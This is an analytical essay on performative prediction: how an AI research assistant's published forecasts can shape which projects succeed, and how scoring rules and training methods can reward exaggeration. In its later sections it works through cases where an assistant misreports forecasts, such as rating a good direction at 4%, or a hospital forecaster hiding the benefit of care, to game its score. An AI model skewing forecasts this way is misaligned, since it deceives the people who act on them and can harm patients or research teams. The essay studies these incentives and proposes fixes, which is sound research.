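Automated checking has improved quickly, which may help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. By July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors in a test with single errors, while the best models a year and a half earlier found about 30%. But a checker that reads only the finished paper can't count reruns that the paper leaves out. It would need the logs of every run, and preferably a way to repeat a few of them.

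A forecast can also influence human judges. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) discusses AI systems that infer people's mental states. Kim argues that a clinician's later judgment isn't independent evidence if the clinician has already seen the system's classification. The same applies to a senior researcher who reads that direction A has a 70% chance of success and, a year later, decides whether its mixed results count as a success.

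### Calibrated forecasts are always available

Even with honest reports on every research direction, calibration would be weak evidence of insight, because a forecaster can achieve it just by adjusting for past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods in which the forecaster keeps a running total of its errors and chooses each new forecast to push that total back toward zero.

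In the simplest version, the forecaster announces 100% if the last project succeeded and 0% if it failed. After 100 projects, its average forecast is within one percentage point of the real success rate, however the projects turn out. These forecasts aren't calibrated, since projects with a forecast of 100% will sometimes fail. But more refined versions also track errors at each forecast level and for each kind of project, and they achieve calibration without any theory of why projects succeed.

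The theorems of 1954 showed that a correct public forecast exists even when people react to it, provided their reaction has no sudden jumps, but not how to find it in practice. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when people react abruptly.

The forecaster first works through a long series of cases, announcing a forecast for each, seeing the result and correcting for its errors. This method would work even against an opponent who heard each forecast before choosing the result, so it also works when people merely react to the forecasts. The forecaster then stops learning, and for each new case it picks one of the earlier rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule it had in that round. Over many new cases, this reproduces the average of the whole series, in which the errors nearly canceled out. The remaining error shrinks with the square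 root of the number of cases, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. That is about as fast as anyone can learn to make calibrated forecasts when nobody reacts to them.

The random choice deals with sudden jumps. In the previous section's safety problem, no single announcement was correct, because researchers abandon the problem once its announced chance of a solution passes 50%. Suppose the assistant faces 70 such problems and randomly picks 40 to announce at just under 50%, with the other 30 at just over 50%. Researchers stay with the 40 and solve 80% of them, or 32. Most leave the other 30, and the few who remain solve 10%, or 3. That makes 35 out of 70, so forecasts of "about 50%" came true 50% of the time. For problems like this one, the assistant has to announce the lower figure in 4/7 of cases and the higher one in 3/7.

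These forecasts are calibrated only for someone who treats 49.9% and 50.1% as the same number. In Perdomo's definition, the forecasts pass a test c if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is close to zero, where x describes the case, p is the forecast, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average result. If c is 1 for theoretical work and 0 for everything else, it makes the same comparison for theoretical work alone. The guarantee for abrupt reactions covers tests that change smoothly with p, so it excludes one that switches on at exactly 50%. Anyone who sorted the 70 problems by their unrounded forecasts would find that a random success outranked a random failure only 16% of the time. The forecasts pass as calibrated and rank the problems almost backward.

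Forecasts can also be calibrated and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. In another of Perdomo's examples, the real chance of success is one percentage point above the announcement if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who announces 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half is calibrated, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% for fair coin tosses. Announcing 0% would have made the outcome almost perfectly predictable, because the real chance would have been 1% and the expected squared error only 0.01. Announcing 100% would have done equally well.

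Comparing the forecasts with the results wouldn't reveal this. Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass the right tests are performatively stable, so a user who judged them by the results they produced would have no reason to switch to different forecasts.

The theorem's assumptions fit research only roughly. It requires each outcome to depend only on its own forecast, but research directions compete for the same money. It also requires that forecasts don't change which cases come up next, but researchers choose what to propose partly based on what they expect funders to like. And if each result takes two years, people's reactions may change long before the forecaster has seen enough results. These are reasons to doubt that an assistant would reach perfect calibration in practice, but they don't make calibration better evidence that it can tell good directions from bad ones.

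### Which scores still mean something

Whether a score is useful depends on what it is used for. A funder who intends to keep following the list can plan a budget with the know-nothing assistant's forecasts, because they give the correct number of successes to expect, 14. But they are no help in deciding which directions should be on the list.

| Question | Calibration | Brier score and ranking |
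|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Still meaningful | Still meaningful, if somebody settles the theorems with low forecasts too |
| Which method would win a fixed test? | Still meaningful, if somebody runs every test with equal tuning | Same |
| How many projects will succeed if we keep following the assistant? | Still meaningful | The Brier score shows how well the forecasts predict individual projects, but not why |
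| Which directions deserve more effort? | Not evidence of good advice | Meaningful only among directions that received equal effort |
| Which approach will become popular? | Meaningful while people react as they did before | Mixes foresight with influence |

Comparing only directions that received equal effort can change which assistant looks better. In the example with sound and flawed directions, the know-nothing assistant looked better than the second assistant over all 100 directions. When only the 20 funded directions are ranked, the know-nothing assistant scores 50%, because it gave them all a 50% forecast. The second assistant scores 80%, because it gave higher forecasts to the ten sound directions, eight of which succeeded, than to the ten flawed ones, two of which succeeded.

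This check covers only the funded directions, and it works only if they received equal effort. If the funder also gave its favorites stronger staff or more time, the forecasts would influence results within that group too. More careful analysis can't always fix this. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when a fixed rule turns a case's features into a forecast, researchers generally can't use the data to separate the forecast's influence from the effect of those features. For example, if an assistant gives every robotics project a high forecast, and all of them then get extra money, there are no robotics projects with low forecasts to compare them with.

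Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify conditions under which the two can be separated. One is that the forecasts are partly random. Another is that they come in coarse steps, so two nearly identical projects can receive different forecasts, much like similar applicants just above and below a funding line. In each case, someone must have recorded the forecasts that people saw and the results.

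## What scoring and training reward when forecasts have influence

A forecaster that believes a project has a 70% chance of success gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 70%, provided the report doesn't change the chance. If the report does change it, the honest report is a fixed point of the response function f, and the forecaster can usually get a better score by reporting something else.

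### Deriving the best report

If an assistant announces p, the direction succeeds with probability f(p), and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise it fails, and the score is p². The expected score, where lower is better, is therefore

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

As p rises, this changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. A forecaster without influence faces only the first term, which is zero when the report matches the real chance. The second term appears because the announcement also moves the outcome. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel there, so

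p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is how much the forecast overstates the real chance. For direction A, where f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the solution is the 63.3% forecast given earlier, at which the real chance is 60.7%.

Now suppose people react more strongly, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The fixed point is still 60%, but the expected score simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which improves as p rises. The report with the best expected score is therefore 100%, even though the real chance is then only 80%.

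| Announced forecast | Real chance, f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p | Expected score | Real chance, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 60% | 0.240 |
| 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.256 | 70% | 0.220 |
| 100% | 68% | 0.320 | 80% | 0.200 |

The cause is the noise in the expected score, f(p)(1 − f(p)), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. If the honest forecast for direction A is 60%, announcing 61% adds about 0.00006 in error and removes about 0.0004 in noise. A small exaggeration improves the expected score because the error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the noise falls in proportion to it.

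When higher forecasts raise the chance of success, the best report lies further from 50% than the fixed point does. A direction with the same slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 30% would get a forecast of 23.3%, and its real chance would be 28.7%. A team comparing it with direction A would see a gap of 40 percentage points, but the real gap would be 32. In a crowded direction, a higher forecast lowers the chance of success. With f(p) = 0.72 − 0.2p, the fixed point is again 60%, but the best report is lower, at 58.6%, which raises the real chance slightly to 60.3%.

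The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, so it never rewards announcing 100% unless success would then be certain. But it still rewards exaggeration. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best report is about 82%, which makes the real chance of success 71%.

### Better scoring rules help only so much

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some response function, even one with a single fixed point. Their proof starts with a world where any forecast comes true, so every report is honest, but some more extreme report scores better than a given report. They then weaken the forecast's influence very slightly, so that only the given report is still exactly right. The more extreme report becomes slightly inaccurate but keeps nearly all of its scoring advantage.

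They also prove that such cases are typical. For a smooth response function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. The Brier equation shows why. Its left side is zero at a fixed point, so its right side must be zero too, which requires a slope of exactly zero or a forecast of exactly 50%.

The same equation limits the error in the best report. Under the Brier score, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from 50%. That distance is at most 50 points, so the error can't exceed half that steepest slope. If ten extra points of announced confidence move the real chance by two points, the error is at most 10 points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 4.5 points.

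Nobody has measured these slopes for research forecasts, but the grant studies give a rough sense of scale. If announced forecasts could change a research direction's chance of success by 16 percentage points, as much as the Dutch grant changed the chance of winning later grants, and the effect were spread evenly across forecasts from 0% to 100%, the error would be at most 8 points. With the effect of about 3 points in Traag and colleagues' larger study, the error would be at most 1.5 points.

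For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Under their rule, the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the forecast p, as eᵏᵖ, and the error is at most the slope divided by k. Keeping the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.5 requires k = 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then roughly 4,000 times as large when the real chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Training an assistant this way would give it very little incentive to distinguish 45% from 50%.

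Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a small error must have similarly lopsided penalties. This remedy is unavailable when there are three or more possible outcomes. For example, if an assistant forecasts which of three directions will produce the first result, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error for a given amount of influence. When influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to the influence.

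They also simulated 948 worlds with five possible outcomes and random reactions to forecasts. The best report under the Brier score was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was more than 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting, but researchers and funders may react nothing like the simulated worlds.

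### Fining the forecaster for misreporting

Another approach is to check the forecaster's honesty directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who is scored and sometimes audited. In one version, the real chance moves part of the way from an initial value toward the announced forecast. If the initial chance is 60%, moving a fifth of the way gives direction A's response function, and moving half of the way gives f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

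If the expected fine is proportional to the square of the misreport, Chan's formula gives these best reports under the Brier score:

| Expected fine | f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p | f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 100% |
| The squared misreport | 61.3% | 65% |
| Five times the squared misreport | 60.4% | 61% |

Even a modest fine removes most of the exaggeration when influence is strong. But no fine of this kind removes all of it, because the fine for a very small misreport is close to zero. Chan proves this for all strictly proper scoring rules, except when the initial chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

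Chan also considers confident forecasts that pull the chance toward 50%, as when supporters of an apparently safe candidate don't bother to vote. The best report is then less extreme than the initial chance. In numerical comparisons, no single scoring rule kept reports closest to honest under both kinds of reaction, so choosing a good rule requires some idea of how people will respond.

Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee and keep the audits. Because the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, the expert earns no more by steering it, and an honest report avoids the fine. However, it is hard to work out what the honest report was. A court might find a bank's private estimate in its documents, but Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. Developers could add a penalty during training, but to calculate it they would need the correct forecast, which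 they wanted the assistant to provide.

### What the training procedure treats as fixed

Using a Brier score doesn't by itself give an assistant the incentive to exaggerate. It also matters whether training lets the outcome change with the forecast.

Suppose an assistant has been announcing 80% for projects whose chance of success is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when it announces p, and 70% of them succeeded. Its developers could lower its forecasts toward 70%, the forecast that would have fitted those results best. Alternatively, they could have it announce different numbers for new projects and keep whichever number scores best after people have reacted. This method raises its forecasts, because announcing 90% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for 80%, and lower scores are better. If repeated, the first method approaches 60% and the second approaches 100%.

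The first method uses only the term 2(p − f(p)) from the Brier equation. Machine learning researchers can do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, connects this technique with honest forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes has the same effect on average, because the algorithm adjusts the forecast while treating each outcome as fixed. Some reinforcement learning methods instead estimate how the whole score changes when the forecast changes. If people see each trial forecast before its outcome occurs, those methods also include the second term.

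Reinforcement learning therefore creates the incentive when it rewards the assistant's forecast according to an outcome that the forecast itself helped produce. It doesn't create the incentive when developers reward new forecasts for matching the known answers to old questions, because those forecasts can't affect the answers.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeatedly fitting a model to the latest outcomes leads to a single stable model. Their theorem has three conditions:

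- The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a minimum amount, γ, as the model's settings move away from the best ones.
- The loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes by no more than β times any change in the settings or the data.
- The data must not react too strongly. If changing the settings by one unit can move the data by at most ε, then ε must be less than γ/β.

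Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability scored with the Brier rule, β and γ are both 2, so the third condition requires the slope of f to stay strictly between −1 and 1. Each round cuts the error to a fifth for direction A and to half for f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Even when forecasts only weakly influence outcomes, retraining may never settle on one forecast under some loss functions. Suppose the share of projects that succeed is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p when the assistant announces a forecast of p, and developers score forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the assistant announces 100%, 40% of projects succeed, and the forecast that best fits those results is 0%. If it then announces 0%, 60% succeed, and the best fit is 100%. Retraining would alternate between these two forecasts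 forever. With the Brier score, it would settle at 50%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if any condition fails. Retraining may still settle, as it did near 10% or 90% in the earlier example with three fixed points, where f was steeper than 1 at the middle one. The conditions rule out such cases by ensuring only one stable point.

For research, slow convergence may be the larger problem. If projects take two years to resolve and the slope is 0.2, an assistant that starts 20 points too high needs two rounds, or four years, to get within one point. With a slope of 0.5, it needs five rounds, or ten years. These figures assume that there are enough projects to measure each success rate accurately and that people keep reacting in the same way throughout.

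Retraining removes the reward for exaggeration. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the stable points that retraining reaches to echo chambers, because the data collected at those points never contradict the model.

### How the incentive can return

Developers can bring back the incentive when they choose between trained models. Suppose they release several versions of an assistant, let a different group of researchers act on each version's forecasts, and keep the one with the best score. Even if training treated every outcome as fixed, this selection favors versions whose forecasts make outcomes more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about an automated search for better learning algorithms.

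The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage from exaggerating depends heavily on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a version that always announces 100% beats an honest one by 0.04 on average. If outcomes are independent, developers would need roughly 400 resolved forecasts from each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. For direction A, the best exaggeration improves the score by only 0.0007, so they would need about 240,000 from each. If influence on research is weak, this advantage would therefore seldom determine which version developers choose by score, because chance differences between the scores would be much larger.

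Dividing influence among many forecasters would also weaken the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market's forecasts are close to fixed points when each trader has little weight. Suppose ten assistants report separately, the team sees only their average, and each receives a Brier score for its own report. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, each assistant's best report is about 61%, compared with 100% for a single assistant. This works only if the assistants act independently. Ten copies of the same model, trained on their combined score, could shift their reports together and have as much influence as a single assistant.

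### The Predict-O-Matic

In his 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski explored how a prediction machine might come to manipulate the world. A company builds a system that learns to predict almost anything, and people begin to suspect that it could make self-fulfilling predictions. The story raises the question of whether the machine would need a goal to behave this way, or whether ordinary training for accuracy could produce the behavior.

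An engineer in the story explains that the machine doesn't separate its answer from the event it expects to observe. Asking it how likely the event is, given its answer, would mean asking how likely the event is, given that it happens, so it's hard to see how the machine could compare the effects of several answers and choose the one it could best fulfill.

Some readers replied that the troubling behavior need not arise by default. Today's learning algorithms look for patterns in whatever data they receive and don't automatically treat data about themselves differently. A system trained on a fixed collection of past situations and outcomes can't change those outcomes, so training doesn't reward it for finding self-fulfilling forecasts. It may learn that a certain machine often makes accurate predictions without learning that it is that machine.

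One objection is that a model that predicts the world and also contains a description of itself stores much of the same information twice. Training tends to favor simpler models, so it might merge the two and give the system something like self-awareness. Supporters of the original reply answered that a system can reuse its own prediction machinery without recognizing itself as an object in the world. The disagreement is about what large models learn internally, and it can't be settled by looking at the shape of a scoring rule.

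Both sides agreed more about training. If developers let the system make public predictions and then reward it for those that come true, its predictions become more like actions, and training can favor self-fulfilling ones. This pressure is absent if they train the system on old data and then freeze it.

### Fixed points without self-awareness or intent

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a system could still find fixed points, where the forecast and the outcome agree, without being self-aware. Suppose it has inferred from past data that some other predictor is always right. It drafts a story about the future in which that predictor forecasts success for direction A, works out how people would respond to the forecast, and concludes that A would fail. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor is always right, so the system revises the forecast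 and works through the consequences again until the forecast and the outcome agree.

In this example, the system is only trying to make its story consistent, not to influence anyone. The post later adds that this outcome isn't certain, because repairing one part of the story could make another less plausible. But a consistent story would still be among the most plausible, so a good search should tend to find it.

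Repeated use could have the same effect, as in the earlier examples where an assistant kept correcting its forecast. Two assistants with no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each receives the other's forecasts.

In a simple example, an assistant predicts each week whether research direction A or B will produce the next result. If it names A, A produces the result 99% of the time and B produces it the other 1%. If it names B, B always produces the result. The assistant doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts. It names each direction as often as that direction has recently produced results.

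If the assistant starts by naming A 90% of the time, A produces 89.1% of the results, so the assistant names A slightly less often in the next round of learning. After 100 rounds it names A about a third of the time, and eventually it names only B. This happens because the assistant copies past frequencies, though someone who saw the whole history might suspect that it had steered the team toward the one direction it could predict perfectly.

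These routes lead to fixed points, while directly optimizing for the best score usually leads away from them. This matters for safety because a forecast at a fixed point is at least accurate. However, a system can reach a harmful fixed point without preferring it.

### Assistants that learn from research they influenced

Wen et al. and Mule et al. each trained systems to compare research ideas using results that already existed, so training did not reward the systems for influencing those results. Training on old forecasting questions doesn't reward influence either, provided the model's new answers can't affect how the questions resolve.

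A company could instead publish an assistant's research forecasts, wait for researchers to act on them, and train the next version on the outcomes. Ordinary fitting would then push the forecasts toward a stable point if people's reactions were mild and regular enough, but rewarding the public forecasts for their final scores could teach the assistant to exaggerate. Both predictions follow from the mathematics, but it is conjecture whether they describe any real research assistant. The evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and thought experiments, not from tests of assistants whose forecasts changed what researchers did.

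Training on scientific literature creates a slower loop. If an assistant recommends a research direction, more people work on it and publish papers about it, and later models train on those papers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "data feedback loops" for cases where a model's outputs affect later models' training data. They cite a proof that models trained partly on their own outputs can stabilize if those outputs make up a small enough share of the training data. The proof covers model-generated data, not papers by people who followed a model's advice, so it applies to research only by analogy.

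Older papers would probably slow the loop, but they could also keep the forecasts inaccurate. Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to old papers, in which 40% of projects succeeded, and recent results, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. After each round its forecast becomes

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × f(p) = 0.35 + 0.25p.

The forecasts settle at 46.7%, while 53.3% of current projects succeed. The old papers make the forecasts too low, and the low forecasts discourage some of the effort that would have raised the success rate to 60%.

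This example assumes that the success rates in the literature are accurate. If researchers publish successes more often than failures, a popular direction could look better than it is, and a later assistant might recommend it more strongly. An assistant might also read about the accuracy of AI research forecasts and start treating other assistants' predictions as facts about the future. That would make the consistency search described above possible, but this is a further conjecture, since nobody has shown that assistants forecast research this way.

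An assistant trained with the right incentives may not keep following them, because, as Oesterheld and colleagues caution, a trained model may pursue a different objective when it meets new cases. An assistant trained only on settled questions could therefore still take its audience into account once people consult it. Conversely, an assistant with a reason to exaggerate might never learn to, especially if its influence is weak and results arrive slowly. Finding out whether an assistant skews its forecasts requires testing it directly, since its training history shows only which behavior developers rewarded.

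## Forecasts conditional on the effort a direction receives

A team can remove much of this feedback by asking how likely a direction is to succeed if three people work on it for six months, and how likely it is to succeed if nobody does, instead of asking whether it will succeed. These conditional forecasts may still affect how many people the team assigns, but that doesn't make them wrong, because each one states the effort it assumes.

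Return to the team of six, whose assistant gave direction A 70% and direction B 30%. Suppose these are the real chances that somebody publishes the result within a year:

| The team's effort over six months | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 25% |
| One person on Friday afternoons | 20% | 30% |
| Three people | 45% | 50% |
| Five people | 70% | 75% |

The chances of success with nobody working on a direction are above zero because another group might get the result. Both of the assistant's forecasts were correct for the staffing that followed, with five people on A and one person working on B on Fridays. But B has a better chance than A at every level of effort.

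Staffing A was still better than the alternatives. It gives 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00 expected successes, compared with 0.95 for either swapping the two directions or putting three people on each. B is more likely to work without the team's help, but A gains more from that help. The team could not have learned either fact from the original forecasts.

An unconditional forecast is an average over levels of effort, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is an 80% chance that A gets five people, and otherwise it gets Friday afternoons, its overall chance is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Announcing a forecast can change the 80%, but not the 70% or the 20%. Suppose that announcing p makes the chance of full staffing 0.56 + 0.4p. Then A's real chance of success is

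f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5(0.56 + 0.4p) = 0.48 + 0.2p,

which is the response function that A has had since the first section. All of its slope comes from staffing.

### When a correct forecast must exist

Boeken and colleagues worked out when a condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the stated condition, and nothing hidden may influence both the condition and the outcome. In that case,

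P(success | effort, announced forecast) = P(success | effort).

The forecast doesn't appear on the right side, so there is one correct answer however people react to it.

In their Covid example, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many infections, and distancing prevents those infections. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one to many, so no forecast is correct. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, and infections stay low, as predicted.

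A conditional forecast also works in the earlier example, where researchers abandoned a safety problem whenever the announced chance of solving it passed 50%. No single number was correct in that case, but the forecast "80% if researchers stay, 10% if they leave" is correct. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under different pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse for a forecaster who knows which things can affect which, but not how strongly. If the forecast can affect the outcome by any path that avoids the condition, a correct forecast might still exist but isn't guaranteed, because people could react along that path in a way that makes every forecast wrong.

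Even a correct conditional forecast includes claims that nobody tests. Once policymakers impose distancing, nobody sees how many infections there would have been without it. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish between being right about the condition that occurs and being right about the others. Whatever staffing a research team chooses, its results test only two of the eight numbers in the table for A and B, one for each direction.

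### What a headcount leaves out

A forecast conditional on "three people for six months" can still affect the outcome, because the condition specifies only the number of people and the time. Suppose A has a 60% chance of success with three experienced researchers and a 30% chance with three newcomers. If a confident forecast attracts the experienced ones, it raises the chance of success even though the headcount stays the same. It could also raise morale or, as described earlier, make judges more lenient.

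The forecast for "nobody" could also become inaccurate if other groups read it. A published forecast that B has a 25% chance without the team might lead three more laboratories to work on B, so the condition would need to include their effort too.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a diner choosing where to have lunch. A forecaster predicts how much the diner will enjoy each restaurant, but the question doesn't specify the dish. A prediction of a disappointing meal can lead the diner to order something cheap, which is then disappointing.

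The team can specify the people, the budget and the test for success in the condition, which leaves the forecast fewer ways to influence the result other than by changing the amount of effort. But four levels of staffing, three lengths of time and five possible leaders already require 60 forecasts for one direction, and morale is hard to specify at all. Nobody has measured how much of a forecast's influence on research comes from something other than changes in the amount of effort.

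### Observed effort and assigned effort

A conditional question can also be ambiguous. "How likely is success if five people work on this?" could mean "if we observe five people working on it" or "if we assign five people to it". The answers can differ a lot because teams usually have reasons for staffing some directions more heavily than others.

Suppose a laboratory has a record of 100 research directions, half of which had a promising early result. A promising direction has a 70% chance of success with five people working on it and a 50% chance with one. For the other directions, the chances are 20% and 10%. The laboratory assigned five people to each of 40 promising directions and 10 of the others, and one person to each of the rest.

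| Staffing | Success rate in the record | Chance if the laboratory assigns this staffing to a direction picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 60% | 45% |
| One person | 18% | 30% |

Assigning five people to a direction raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points, although the difference in the record is 42. An assistant that had learned from the record without seeing the early results would forecast 60% and 18%. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated as long as the laboratory kept assigning people in the same way. If the laboratory responded to those forecasts by putting five people on every direction, its success rate would be 45%.

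The error can also be in the opposite direction. If managers send extra people to struggling projects, heavily staffed projects will fail more often, and extra staff may look useless or even harmful.

The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner, have more money and smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D may reduce the risk of death only a little.

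Dynomight mainly criticizes futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use conditional prediction markets to guide decisions. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if someone makes a certain decision, and they get their money back if no one does. An example with two coins shows why the refund causes problems. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for both coins. The organizer then flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

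Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise and the trader will win. When somebody ran this market on Manifold, a prediction market site, traders made the predicted mistake and pushed coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, though this was only one market.

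A research assistant could give a misleading answer for the same reason, without any betting. Suppose there is a 59% chance that direction B will work if five people work on it, and a 41% chance that it will fail however many people work on it. The team plans a small pilot study that will show which is true, and will assign five people to B only if the pilot succeeds. If asked how likely B is to work with five people on it, the assistant could correctly answer 100%, because B will get five people only after a successful pilot. But if the team skipped the pilot because of this answer and assigned five people to B, its chance of success would be 59%.

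Dynomight also proves that no payment formula solves the problem if traders get refunds whenever the price ends up too low. Two traders might agree about every case in which their bets would stand but disagree about the cases that end in a refund. They should then place the same bets, even though they disagree about what would happen if somebody simply made the decision.

One commenter replied that traders can't count on a refund when their own bids are large enough to determine which coin the organizer flips. If so, the overpricing might mostly affect options that are unlikely to win, and the market's top choice would still be reliable. The Manifold result doesn't support this, because the worse coin had the higher price.

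In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says it arises when the market sets its prices, new information comes out, and the decision-maker then acts on that information. A team can therefore avoid the bias by telling the assistant everything it knows and committing to a decision before it learns more. It should also ask what will happen if it puts five people on B from Monday regardless of what the pilot shows.

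### Talking down a good direction

An assistant can be rewarded for a false answer even when the conditional question is well worded, because the team can score only the forecast for the direction it chooses. Suppose a team will put all its people on one direction and always picks the one with the higher forecast. With that effort, A has a 60% chance of success and C has a 5% chance, and the assistant knows this.

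| Forecast for A | Forecast for C | Team chooses | Real chance of success | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 4% | 5% | C | 5% | 0.0475 |

By reporting A at 4%, the assistant cuts its expected score to about a fifth. The team ends up with a direction that almost certainly fails, as the assistant accurately forecast. The assistant's forecast for A, which nobody tests, was 56 points too low.

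Overstating the bad direction's chance of success doesn't work nearly as well. If the assistant reported 61% for C, the team would choose C and test the false forecast, so the expected Brier score would be 0.36. The score penalizes a false forecast for a direction only if the team chooses it.

Hudson gives an example from intensive care, where some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a forecaster honestly reports both numbers, the hospital gives the extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports that the risk with extra care is above 90%, the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster's expected score is then 0.09, which is better, but the patients' risk of dying is 70 percentage points higher.

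In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula can't solve this problem under three assumptions:

- There is one forecaster.
- The decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.
- The scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats success and failure alike.

Under these assumptions, no rule can both strictly reward honesty about the chosen option and remove every incentive to misreport the others. For a yes-or-no result, this is because any symmetric, strictly proper rule gives an honest forecaster its lowest expected score when the chance of success is 50%, and a higher one as that chance approaches 0% or 100%. The forecaster therefore expects the same score from a direction with a 5% chance of success as from one with a 95% chance, and a higher score than from one with a 60% chance. It does best if the team chooses the direction with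 the most predictable result, even if that result is likely to be failure.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that allows the decision-maker to choose in any way. For example, a funder might support A if the forecast for C is exactly 5%, the correct figure, and support C otherwise. An assistant that reports C at 7% instead of 5% improves its expected score from 0.24 to 0.0479, so it has a reason to misreport its forecast even for the direction the funder chooses. Although no real funder behaves quite like this, the example shows that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee honesty without some assumption about how people use the forecasts.

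*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using anything like a prediction market to make real decisions as a hard problem, and cites Othman and Sandholm's result. One solution is for the team to choose partly at random, since Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues show that strict honesty about every option requires each to have some chance of being chosen. Two other solutions let the team keep choosing the direction that looks best.

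### Scoring assistants against each other

Hudson proposes consulting at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. With two assistants, each gets its own Brier score minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses. If both are equally accurate, both get zero whether the team chooses an easy direction or a hard one, so they gain nothing by steering the team toward an easy one.

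The team also needs a rule for when the assistants disagree. In Hudson's main version, the team uses the more favorable forecast for each direction. Suppose the first assistant gives A 4% and the second gives it 60%, while both give C 5%. The team chooses A because of the second assistant's forecast. The first assistant's expected Brier score is then (0.04 − 0.60)² + 0.24 = 0.55, against 0.24 for the second, so the first loses by 0.31.

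If both assistants report A at 4%, the team chooses C and the assistants tie. But either assistant could win 0.31 by switching to 60%, which would make the team choose A. If one assistant overstates C so much that the team chooses it, a rival that honestly reported C at 5% will win. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no assistant can gain by changing its own report, the team chooses the best direction and gets an honest forecast for it.

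The proof assumes that every assistant knows the true chances. If they honestly disagree, a team that uses the more favorable forecast would tend to choose directions that one assistant overrates. Hudson shows that with two assistants, the team can average the forecasts instead, provided its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Real assistants would have gaps in what they know, and Hudson leaves the case where they have different information to future work.

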